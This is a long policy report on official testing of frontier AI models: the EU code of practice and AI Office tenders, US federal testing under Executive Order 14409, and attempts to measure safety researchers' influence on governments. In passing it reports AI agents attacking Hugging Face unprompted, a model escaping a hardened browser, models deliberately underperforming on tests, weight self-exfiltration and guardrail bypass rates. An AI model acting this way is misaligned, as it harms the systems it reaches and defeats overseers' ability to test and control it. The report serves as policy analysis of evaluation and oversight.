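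The human experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand, practise for hours and win bonuses of £1,000, but the AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. The AI kept its advantage even after the researchers gave the experts a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at important moments.

The advantage seems to come largely from speed. An AI system can produce a great deal of relevant information before a person has finished typing a sentence. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A tester who limits the length of a model's replies could therefore miss most of the danger. Limiting length might also work as a safeguard, though it would make the model less useful for legitimate work.

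The study supports the drafters' claim that manipulation depends on a model's capability, while discrimination often doesn't. It does not show that AI can swing an election, because a campaign would first have to get people to start a conversation with its chatbot and keep reading, and opponents could use the same models. Persuading people with accurate information is not harmful manipulation. A developer assessing the risk under the code would need to know how much of the effect remains outside an experiment and how often the model misleads people to achieve it.

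The code has already affected company policy. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly for the code and included a tier for harmful manipulation, although its Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion. The legal requirement best explains the difference. Google DeepMind's change is harder to attribute to the code. It came two months after the final code, which Google signed, but the company's researchers had already helped write the 2023 paper that listed manipulation as a danger. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a developer policy that METR keeps online, is a smaller sign of the code's effect. It uses the code's four risks as its "four primary risk categories".

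### What a signatory must test and report

Before it puts a covered model on the market, a signatory must complete the whole process for each risk it has identified. It writes scenarios in which the harm could happen and sets out the steps that would lead to it. The code calls this "systemic risk modelling" and notes that many people use the term interchangeably with "threat modelling". Every signatory must therefore now use a method that safety researchers developed.

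The company then tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk levels it defined in advance. For the four specified risks, these levels must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. If a company had defined its highest level for manipulation as persuading people better than human experts do, it would probably need to define a higher one after the June 2026 study.

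The tests can include question sets, simulated attacks, attempts to defeat safeguards, and human uplift studies such as the laboratory trial with novices. Some testing must be open-ended so that testers might find unexpected behaviour. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations.

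Outside evaluators must also test the model unless the company searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process.

The company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report contains all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These samples let officials check, for example, whether a model scored low because it couldn't do the task or because it refused to try. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or it is about to replace the model. It must keep its documentation for ten years after the model's release.

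Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the code includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. European incident reporting therefore includes ARC Evals' 2023 scenario, although self-replication is not listed as a separate risk that signatories must assess.

These duties go well beyond California's. Signatories also commit to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic made this commitment by signing, and it still applies even though the company dropped its own unconditional promise to pause, which it did in February 2026. But the code doesn't prescribe any threshold or particular test. Each company writes its own standard for acceptable risk and has to justify it to the AI Office, so much depends on whether the office can recognise a bad justification.

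### The limits of public benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score, are the cheapest way to test a model. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) examined whether they are suitable for this purpose by mapping the questions in existing benchmarks to the code's categories. A count of this kind yields a coverage share:

coverage share of a category = questions that match the category ÷ all questions counted

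A category's share of the test questions depends on which total is used. If a collection has 10,000 questions, of which 4,000 match some category in the code and 40 concern evading human oversight, those 40 make up 0.4% of all the questions but 1% of the relevant ones. Adding thousands of questions about factual errors would also lower the share of all questions, even though the number of questions about evading oversight would stay the same.

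Counting questions also gives a poor picture of how well a risk is tested. A multiple-choice question about network security counts as much as a task that requires a model to break into a realistic network. The count would leave out the laboratory trial with 153 novices because it is not a benchmark. Developers and governments also keep many of their most relevant tests private so that models cannot train on them and attackers cannot learn from them. The share of questions about biological weapons may therefore be low because those tests are sensibly kept secret.

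A low share is still a reason to be cautious about relying on public benchmarks alone. It matters most for the exception that lets a company skip outside evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To use it, the company has to show, among other things, that the model scores no higher than an earlier one on benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk. If the available benchmarks barely test the ability to evade oversight, two models could have the same scores and differ greatly in that ability.

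### The AI Office buys its own tests

The AI Office does not intend to rely only on the companies' results. It offered contracts worth €9,080,000 for outside help with assessing risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender had six parts, or lots, five of them for particular risks. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives their budgets:

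| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.0 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million |

This leaves about €1.08 million for the sixth lot. The first four lots match the code's specified risks. With the fifth, the office also funds work on broader risks to society, which the code leaves largely to the companies' judgement.

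The contractors have more influence than a supplier of ready-made tests would. Under the tender notice, in AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, they are to hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, scenarios and "corresponding thresholds" for each subject. They also build new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use. The code lets each company set its own thresholds, so officials will need some of their own to judge whether a company's are reasonable, and the contractors will help write these.

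Safety research organisations have won at least part of this work. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological tests for the first lot, in a consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI that also includes SaferAI and GovAI. SecureBio had earlier won a contract from the American government's testing centre to develop similar tests. The EU and the United States may come to measure biological risk in similar ways because both hired SecureBio. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* reports that FAR.AI will also try to make models behave manipulatively, as a subcontractor on the fourth lot.

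Officials chose the subjects before they hired the specialists, as with the American chemistry benchmark. Here, though, the specialists also help describe how the harm would happen and how much capability is too much, which gives them more influence over the content of an official test than a citation or a seat on an advisory board would. Only a few organisations are involved. One of them, SaferAI, has graded companies' frameworks, belongs to the consortium that will help the Commission assess those companies' models, and campaigns for the Commission to use its powers.

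### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

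Days earlier, SaferAI and other groups had published a letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The letter came after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and while the Trump administration was criticising European fines on American technology companies.

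The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can test a model itself.

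The Commission became more explicit after further incidents with AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. He added that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. These accounts describe questions and warnings, not a completed test or a fine.

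The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of independent experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports the appointment of 60 experts to the panel. Under the Act, an alert from the panel can lead the Commission to apply the systemic risk rules to a model even if its training used less computing power than the threshold.

When enforcement began, the Commission said that developers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as the code's four risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act allows this because it defines systemic risk more broadly than the code's list. The AI Office could therefore use the tests it is buying for sociotechnical risks to question a company's conclusion that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model.

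## Cyberattack: US federal testing from 2023 to 2026

The US government has narrowed its main testing programme since 2023. President Biden's definition of a dangerous model covered weapons, cyberattack and deception, but the programme President Trump ordered in June 2026 covers only cyberattack. Officials already knew that hacking was dangerous, so the US tests show how much safety research organisations matter when the government doesn't need them to identify the threat.

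### Where the cyber scenarios came from

In the simplest scenario, a model helps people with little skill carry out attacks. Security specialists had worried for decades about "script kiddies", people who run hacking tools they could not have written and may not understand. AI testers added the measurement of uplift.

A model might also find software flaws automatically, faster than anyone can repair them. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which seven automated systems found, exploited and patched flaws without human help. Biden's 2023 order named the automated discovery of flaws as a danger, an idea that could have come from the government's own security experts.

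The third scenario is an AI agent that carries out an entire attack. Safety researchers have a stronger claim to this scenario than to the first two, because ARC Evals had described a model that supports itself through cybercrime, and Shevlane and colleagues had listed avoiding detection inside a network as a dangerous ability. But most of Shevlane's co-authors worked for AI companies, and a company later wrote the threshold that mattered most in 2026.

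### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, it was meant to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring interested groups together in a consortium. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

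In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but national security became the centre's main subject. Its new tasks included running unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and the misuse of biology and chemistry, and examining foreign models for backdoors and "covert malicious behavior". The concern there was with adversaries' technology rather than scheming, in which a model develops aims of its own. By December, NIST was describing the centre's work with developers as voluntary testing for "priority national security capabilities".

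The American centre therefore kept hacking and weapons among its tasks after its name changed, as the British institute had earlier that year. The British institute also kept testing for self-replication and deception, which Investing News Network does not list among the American centre's tasks.

The centre then lost two directors. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. People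 who moved into government from AI companies and research groups helped build Britain's testing body, but in Washington a dispute with a researcher's former employer may have been enough to close that route.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. White House officials told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished a new executive order. This did not itself cancel the agreements, and the centre continued testing models internally. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

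The centre took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump signed an order on the term "Super Intelligence" on 29 September, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Safety researchers had for years used "superintelligence" as a warning about systems that outthink people. Trump's order, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), chose the term for "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, so the shared word is little evidence that safety researchers influenced the government.

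### The results that raised concern

Until 2026, the Trump administration had mostly left AI developers alone. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) gives several reasons why it became more cautious, including cases in which models bypassed their guardrails and the dispute with Anthropic. Klare also cites Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in existing code. Anthropic and the administration at first tried to restrict access to the model, but experts soon concluded that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or would have them before long.

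The British AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range requires a 32-step attack. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later round.

The two rounds don't prove that the model had improved. If its true success rate was 45% both times, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about a quarter of the time. It matters more that the model completed the attack at all, because small errors add up over many steps. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model that was 90% reliable at each one would complete all 32 only about 3% of the time. It would need to be about 96% reliable to finish in three attempts out of ten, and about 98% reliable to finish in six. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make an attack that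 almost always fails succeed often, which gives officials little warning.

A success rate on a simulated network is a poor guide to how an attack would fare against an organisation with an alert security team, which may notice the intruder halfway through and shut it out. It is a better guide for the many organisations without such a team.

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra in September rested on harder targets. The company has a "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. According to Al Bayan's *ألتمان*, a report in an Emirati newspaper, a model reaches this level in either of two ways:

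- It finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in well-protected critical systems, and develops working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a complete attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The first scenario is the older one, automated discovery, and the second is an agent that runs its own attack. In expert-led tests, OpenAI's Astra broke out of a hardened web browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. Astra became OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, and the company planned to limit access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

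OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for the previous model. This is a large improvement, but by that figure about one attempt in 12 still succeeds, so the restrictions are no great obstacle to someone who can keep trying. OpenAI also admits that the safeguards sometimes block legitimate security work. Al Bayan points out that outsiders can hardly assess such claims without independent confirmation.

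The rating placed burdens on OpenAI, which is some reason to doubt that the company exaggerated these abilities out of pride. It had to apply stronger safeguards during development, and in August it had already paused parts of its work on Astra because early tests suggested that the model might reach the level.

A company and a British government institute produced the best-known evidence on these two models. Independent research groups had little visible part in that work. Their influence was less direct, through the institute's early staff and METR's work on capability thresholds.

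### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after calling off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Much of the order concerns defence. For example, it sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches.

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out the testing programme. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, in consultation with other offices. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after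 consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST is only consulted on the programme's design, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government's review period ends when the first partners get the model, although many accounts, including Klare's, describe it as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government's 30 days would end by 1 March, and the banks would then have a month to repair their systems before the public release. Because 30 days is a maximum,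 a developer that offered a week would still meet the order's terms.

The differences from Biden's order go beyond the list of dangers.

| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers in the definition | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; evading human control through deception | Advanced cyber capabilities |
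| How a model qualifies | Public definition, with an interim limit based on computing power | Classified tests and threshold |
| Who sets the conditions | Commerce Department | National security and cyber officials, with the NSA director deciding on each model |
| What developers do | Report their plans, security measures and test results, as a legal duty | Give the government access if they choose |
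| Who runs the tests | Mainly the developers | The government |

The new programme is better in one respect, because government testers with direct access can measure what a model does. Computing power is only a rough sign of danger, and a company reporting on its own model may not have tried hard to find out what the model can do. The NSA also knows far more than most companies about how states attack networks.

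But a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it gave excellent help with a biological weapon or was skilled at deceiving its overseers. Security agencies' older concerns cannot fully explain this choice, because those agencies worry about biological weapons too. The order's timing suggests that officials were reacting to Mythos, whose most alarming ability was finding flaws. The civilian centre still dealt with weapons, and later worked with Scale AI on the DualChem chemistry test.

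Deception, the part of the 2023 definition that drew most on safety research, disappeared from this programme without any apparent resistance inside the government. The crime section of Trump's order shows that officials pictured the danger as human criminals using AI. It directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people who employ AI agents to do it. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Federal guidance did not cover agents acting without instructions until such incidents prompted the change in October.

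The order's use of a capability threshold resembles the company safety frameworks, but it is not clear evidence that researchers influenced the order. Governments have long applied special controls to technology with both civilian and military uses once it reaches a certain level of performance. The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models to sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics under an international export control agreement. Officials familiar with such controls could have designed the programme without drawing on METR's work.

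### How voluntary is it?

The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, so a developer with a dangerous model can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service says the programme could also miss risks if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short.

In practice, the largest developers may find it hard to refuse federal testing. OpenAI gave the administration access to Astra for a review before its release. Sam Altman said the company did not have to, "but we of course did it", as reported in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The government also has ways to put pressure on developers. It had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and it had declared the company a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred it from federal contracts. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls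 the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

That is probably too strong, because the programme lets a company release a model without anyone's approval. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reasons to cooperate that aren't in the order. Developers with less to lose, such as a foreign company that publishes its model's weights, have much less reason to take part.

The dispute with Anthropic also affected testing at the NSA, whose director the order had made the judge of advanced models. Three weeks after the order, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). By late August, the agency's deputy director was saying that it wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

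### Did CAISSI stop publishing?

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that the American testing centre had stopped publishing its research. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that PBS News carried on 8 November, was one example. Its main news was that officials at the centre had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke on condition of anonymity. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money.

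Publication had stopped five months earlier. In June, about a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. The newspaper's sources, also anonymous, said that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI, which had an established relationship with the centre, was urging the administration to preserve it. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

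The White House has not publicly confirmed or denied giving the instruction. In June its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the "entire administration is working closely together". In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

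In October, an anonymous White House official had blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for a plan to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. The official's explanation does not account for the silence about test results.

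The evidence suggests that the centre stopped issuing its regular public assessments of models, but to say it "stopped publishing its research" is also too broad. The results of its joint test of Kimi K3 with Britain became public in July, and its experience of testing models informed the federal guidance on agents in October. The loss of the regular assessments is still serious, because they were the main way for outsiders to learn what the American government had found.

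### Tests that outsiders cannot see

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The framework was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows about Astra's review because Altman talked about it. He called the process "productive" but did not say what the testers had found.

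There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Hickok (2026) is very critical of the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also lets testers use flaws and methods that only intelligence agencies know about. A public test of hacking skill would probably be easier, less like what states actually do, and soon out of date.

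Classification prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the tests. A benchmark might be too easy, or testers might give a model poor tools and conclude that it is harmless. Researchers found such weaknesses in published tests by reading how the testers had set them up. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office. Even security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure may never learn the threshold.

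Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders also don't know which threat models it is based on. The NSA could be testing whether a model can help novices, find security flaws or run a whole attack, and each of these calls for different tests and safeguards. The order's clearinghouse suggests that officials care most about flaws, but the benchmark might focus on something else. The NSA might even have borrowed tasks from safety researchers, so outsiders cannot rule out that research groups influenced the content of the tests, although there is no sign that they influenced the choice of which risk to test.

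Testers can publish results without disclosing every detail of a test. The British institute reported how often Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack, but didn't include instructions for carrying one out. Scale published the scores on DualChem but kept the questions private. The American government could name the scenarios it tests and report how many models reached the threshold, while keeping the tasks classified.

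In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes a different remedy, in which the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres do long-term technical work for the government, and include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a national security centre run by MITRE. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors.

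Such centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Many safety research groups and commercial evaluators would struggle to meet all these conditions. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. The delay could matter because the review period is 30 days at most.

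The centres would be independent of the AI companies but much less so of the government. The Defense Department would appoint them, and the NSA is part of that department, so a laboratory that relies on it for contracts may hesitate to criticise the NSA's test. The proposal is still better than having no outside check, since specialists would see the method and could object to it. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would let companies see why the government had given a competitor early access to a powerful model. The threat models behind the benchmark would stay classified, so researchers who suspected that the NSA was testing for the wrong kind of attack could not check whether they were right.

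## Measuring influence, and the dispute over whose risks are tested

Outsiders can learn little about what shaped classified tests like the NSA's. They can learn more from public documents, but evidence about one agency or one law cannot show how much safety researchers influence governments in general. Researchers have tried to measure that broader influence by classifying many official texts according to the risks they mention, counting the research the texts cite, and tracing the people and money that connect research groups with governments.

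### Which risks official texts mention

The largest classification project uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 American federal documents from the archive whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, including bills that never passed. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document on 24 risks, giving a 1 for no mention of the risk, a 2 for a brief mention, and a 3 for a detailed description of governance measures, typically a paragraph or more.

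For each risk, Hung and colleagues calculated breadth, the share of all documents that mention it, and depth, the share of those documents that cover it in detail (a score of 3). Security flaws in AI systems had the greatest breadth, at 49% (332 documents), but a depth of only 22% (73 of the 332). No risk reached a depth of 50%.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Depth | Place in official testing of frontier models |
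|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 22% | British testers try to defeat developers' safeguards |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26% | Several countries jointly tested agents for data leaks in 2025 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 33% | The main subject of British, EU and American tests |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 43% | No longer a British priority; EU signatories judge whether it is systemic |
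| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 26% | British tests; part of a risk that EU signatories must assess |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5% | Not one of the four risks specified in the EU code |

More than twice as many of the documents mention discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals, and they more often treat discrimination in detail. Official testers of frontier models nevertheless give discrimination much less attention, so how often a risk appears in official texts is evidently a poor guide to whether anyone tests for it. The comparison is rough, because the documents are American and many of the tests are not.

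Safety researchers' influence on the testers could explain the difference, but so could the nature of the two harms. Discrimination usually happens when an employer or agency uses a system to make decisions, so officials can write rules for those users. Hidden aims are part of the model itself, so rules for its users would do little to reveal them.

Most official treatment of AI risks is thin. A forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 policy instruments on eight areas of risk and found substantive provisions in only 12% of the pairings of instrument and risk area. Another 30% had a bare mention, and 58% had nothing. Eleven narrower subjects, including monitoring for deceptive alignment, had almost no coverage in any of the instruments.

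### What the counts can't show

Hung and colleagues' figures count each document equally, so a section of a flood forecasting act about research fellowships at the National Weather Service has the same weight as a major executive order. AGORA also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without naming it, such as ordinary rules on banking or employment. A low count therefore doesn't show that a risk is unregulated.

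The model's mistakes matter most for the rarest risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the classification, found that models tended to overstate coverage in documents with a lot of governance language. If the model wrongly found a risk in 3% of the documents, it would add about 20 false mentions. That would hardly change the figure for security flaws, but it would equal more than half of the 38 mentions of AI pursuing its own goals. The project's *AI Governance Map* warned readers not to rely on its finding that "governance failure" was among the most covered risks, because the model did not apply the category well enough. Hung and colleagues still rank it second, with 267 documents.

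CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the team chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. If 5.6% of documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, a random sample of six would include none of them about 71% of the time. So the team could easily have chosen the model without seeing how well it recognises this risk.

Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with ratings from 272 experts of how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk. For each risk and sector, the researchers rescaled the rating to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Finance, for example, has the highest possible rating for fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is about 0.8. The gaps are useful mainly for ranking sectors, since a document on fraud can't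 always be expected to discuss finance.

Even this example is uncertain, because the paper's appendix swaps the definitions of its "fraud" and "cyberattacks and weapons" categories. If the model used the definitions rather than the names, the 20% describes documents about hacking and weapons, which would be less likely to mention banks. For the same reason, the number of documents that mention cyberattacks and weapons could be either 112 or 160.

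A more basic problem is that safety researchers helped write the categories. *The AI risk repository* (2024) compiled the list of risks from 74 documents, nearly all published after 2020. Its definition of "dangerous capabilities" includes political strategy, situational awareness and self-proliferation, and covers all nine capabilities in Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper except long-horizon planning. A document can match this category even if its author had never heard of the paper.

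### Counting citations

Citations have a direction, because the citing document names its source. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million policy documents in the Overton database. Overton identified a reference to scholarly work in only 7.7% of them. The share was 31.0% for think tanks, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 4.7% for governments.

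Documents on health and the economy cite research more often than those on law and politics. Low citation counts for an AI law may therefore reflect lawyers' habits more than a lack of interest in research.

A few documents also dominate the totals. The median document has no scholarly references, while the longest list has 14,633. To limit the effect of such outliers, Murat and colleagues used a geometric mean:

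average = exp(mean of ln(R + 1)) − 1, where R is the number of references in each document

If nine documents cite nothing and a tenth cites 99 works, the ordinary mean is 9.9, which isn't close to any document's count. The geometric mean, calculated by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, is about 0.6. A study of AI policy that added up citations would mostly measure what a few long reviews cite, such as the International AI Safety Report.

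Citation counts are especially likely to miss AI safety research. Overton identifies scholarly references through Crossref, a registry of publications, and tends to miss work without the registry's permanent identifiers. Many of the threat models behind official tests first appeared as preprints, blog posts or company reports. Overton calls citations "one narrow measure of evidence use" and notes that policy documents often cite a blog post or news story about research instead of the research itself.

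Officials can also use an idea without citing its source. The White House commitments of July 2023 would add nothing to the citation count for safety research, although the item on self-replication probably came from safety researchers originally. Ideas that reach government through a think tank are also hard to trace, because only 7.4% of government documents in the database cite another policy document. A low citation count is therefore weak evidence that researchers had no influence.

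### Following people and money

Tracing staff and funding can reveal connections that citations don't show. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That December Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

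Safety researchers' ideas could therefore plausibly have reached the order through RAND, though the order cites no source for its clause on deception. The reporting is better evidence than a shared phrase because it places particular people close to the drafting. It doesn't show who proposed the clause, or whether officials would have written something similar without RAND.

Career histories can support opposite conclusions. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, ran the research agency of the American intelligence services before becoming the founding director of CSET, which began in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. He later worked in Biden's White House. His move from CSET to the White House could suggest that a philanthropic network was placing its people in government, while his earlier intelligence job fits the view that national security officials chose the agenda.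 People who measure this network's influence may also have received money from it, as CSET did.

A grant is also not enough to predict what its recipient will conclude. A month after Politico's December report, RAND published its study finding that chatbots had not measurably changed the risk of a biological attack, a result that a funder seeking only alarming findings would not have wanted.

Co-authorship is easier to count than informal advice. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It distinguished research on safety, such as scheming and existential risk, from research on ethics, such as social bias and other present harms. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups.

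How striking this is depends on the size of the groups. If they were equal and researchers chose partners at random, 50% of collaborations would stay within a group. If one group had 90% of the researchers, the figure would be 82%. Roytburg and Miller also found that researchers from different groups were further apart in the wider network, which strengthens their case. This separation makes a government that recruits through one group more likely to hear little from the other. But both groups are insular, and the separation doesn't show which one officials listen to.

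### Lists from China and Africa

The American and British network's influence would matter less if researchers outside it identified the same risks on their own. Two Chinese documents and one African study allow a partial check of whether they did.

China's official *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in September 2024, warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Version 2.0, published a year later under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, also covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the American programmes, it puts these dangers in the same document as discrimination, effects on employment and emotional dependence on human-like AI.

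The second document is closer to Western company policies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. The laboratory then tested models in seven areas:

- cyberattack
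- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion.

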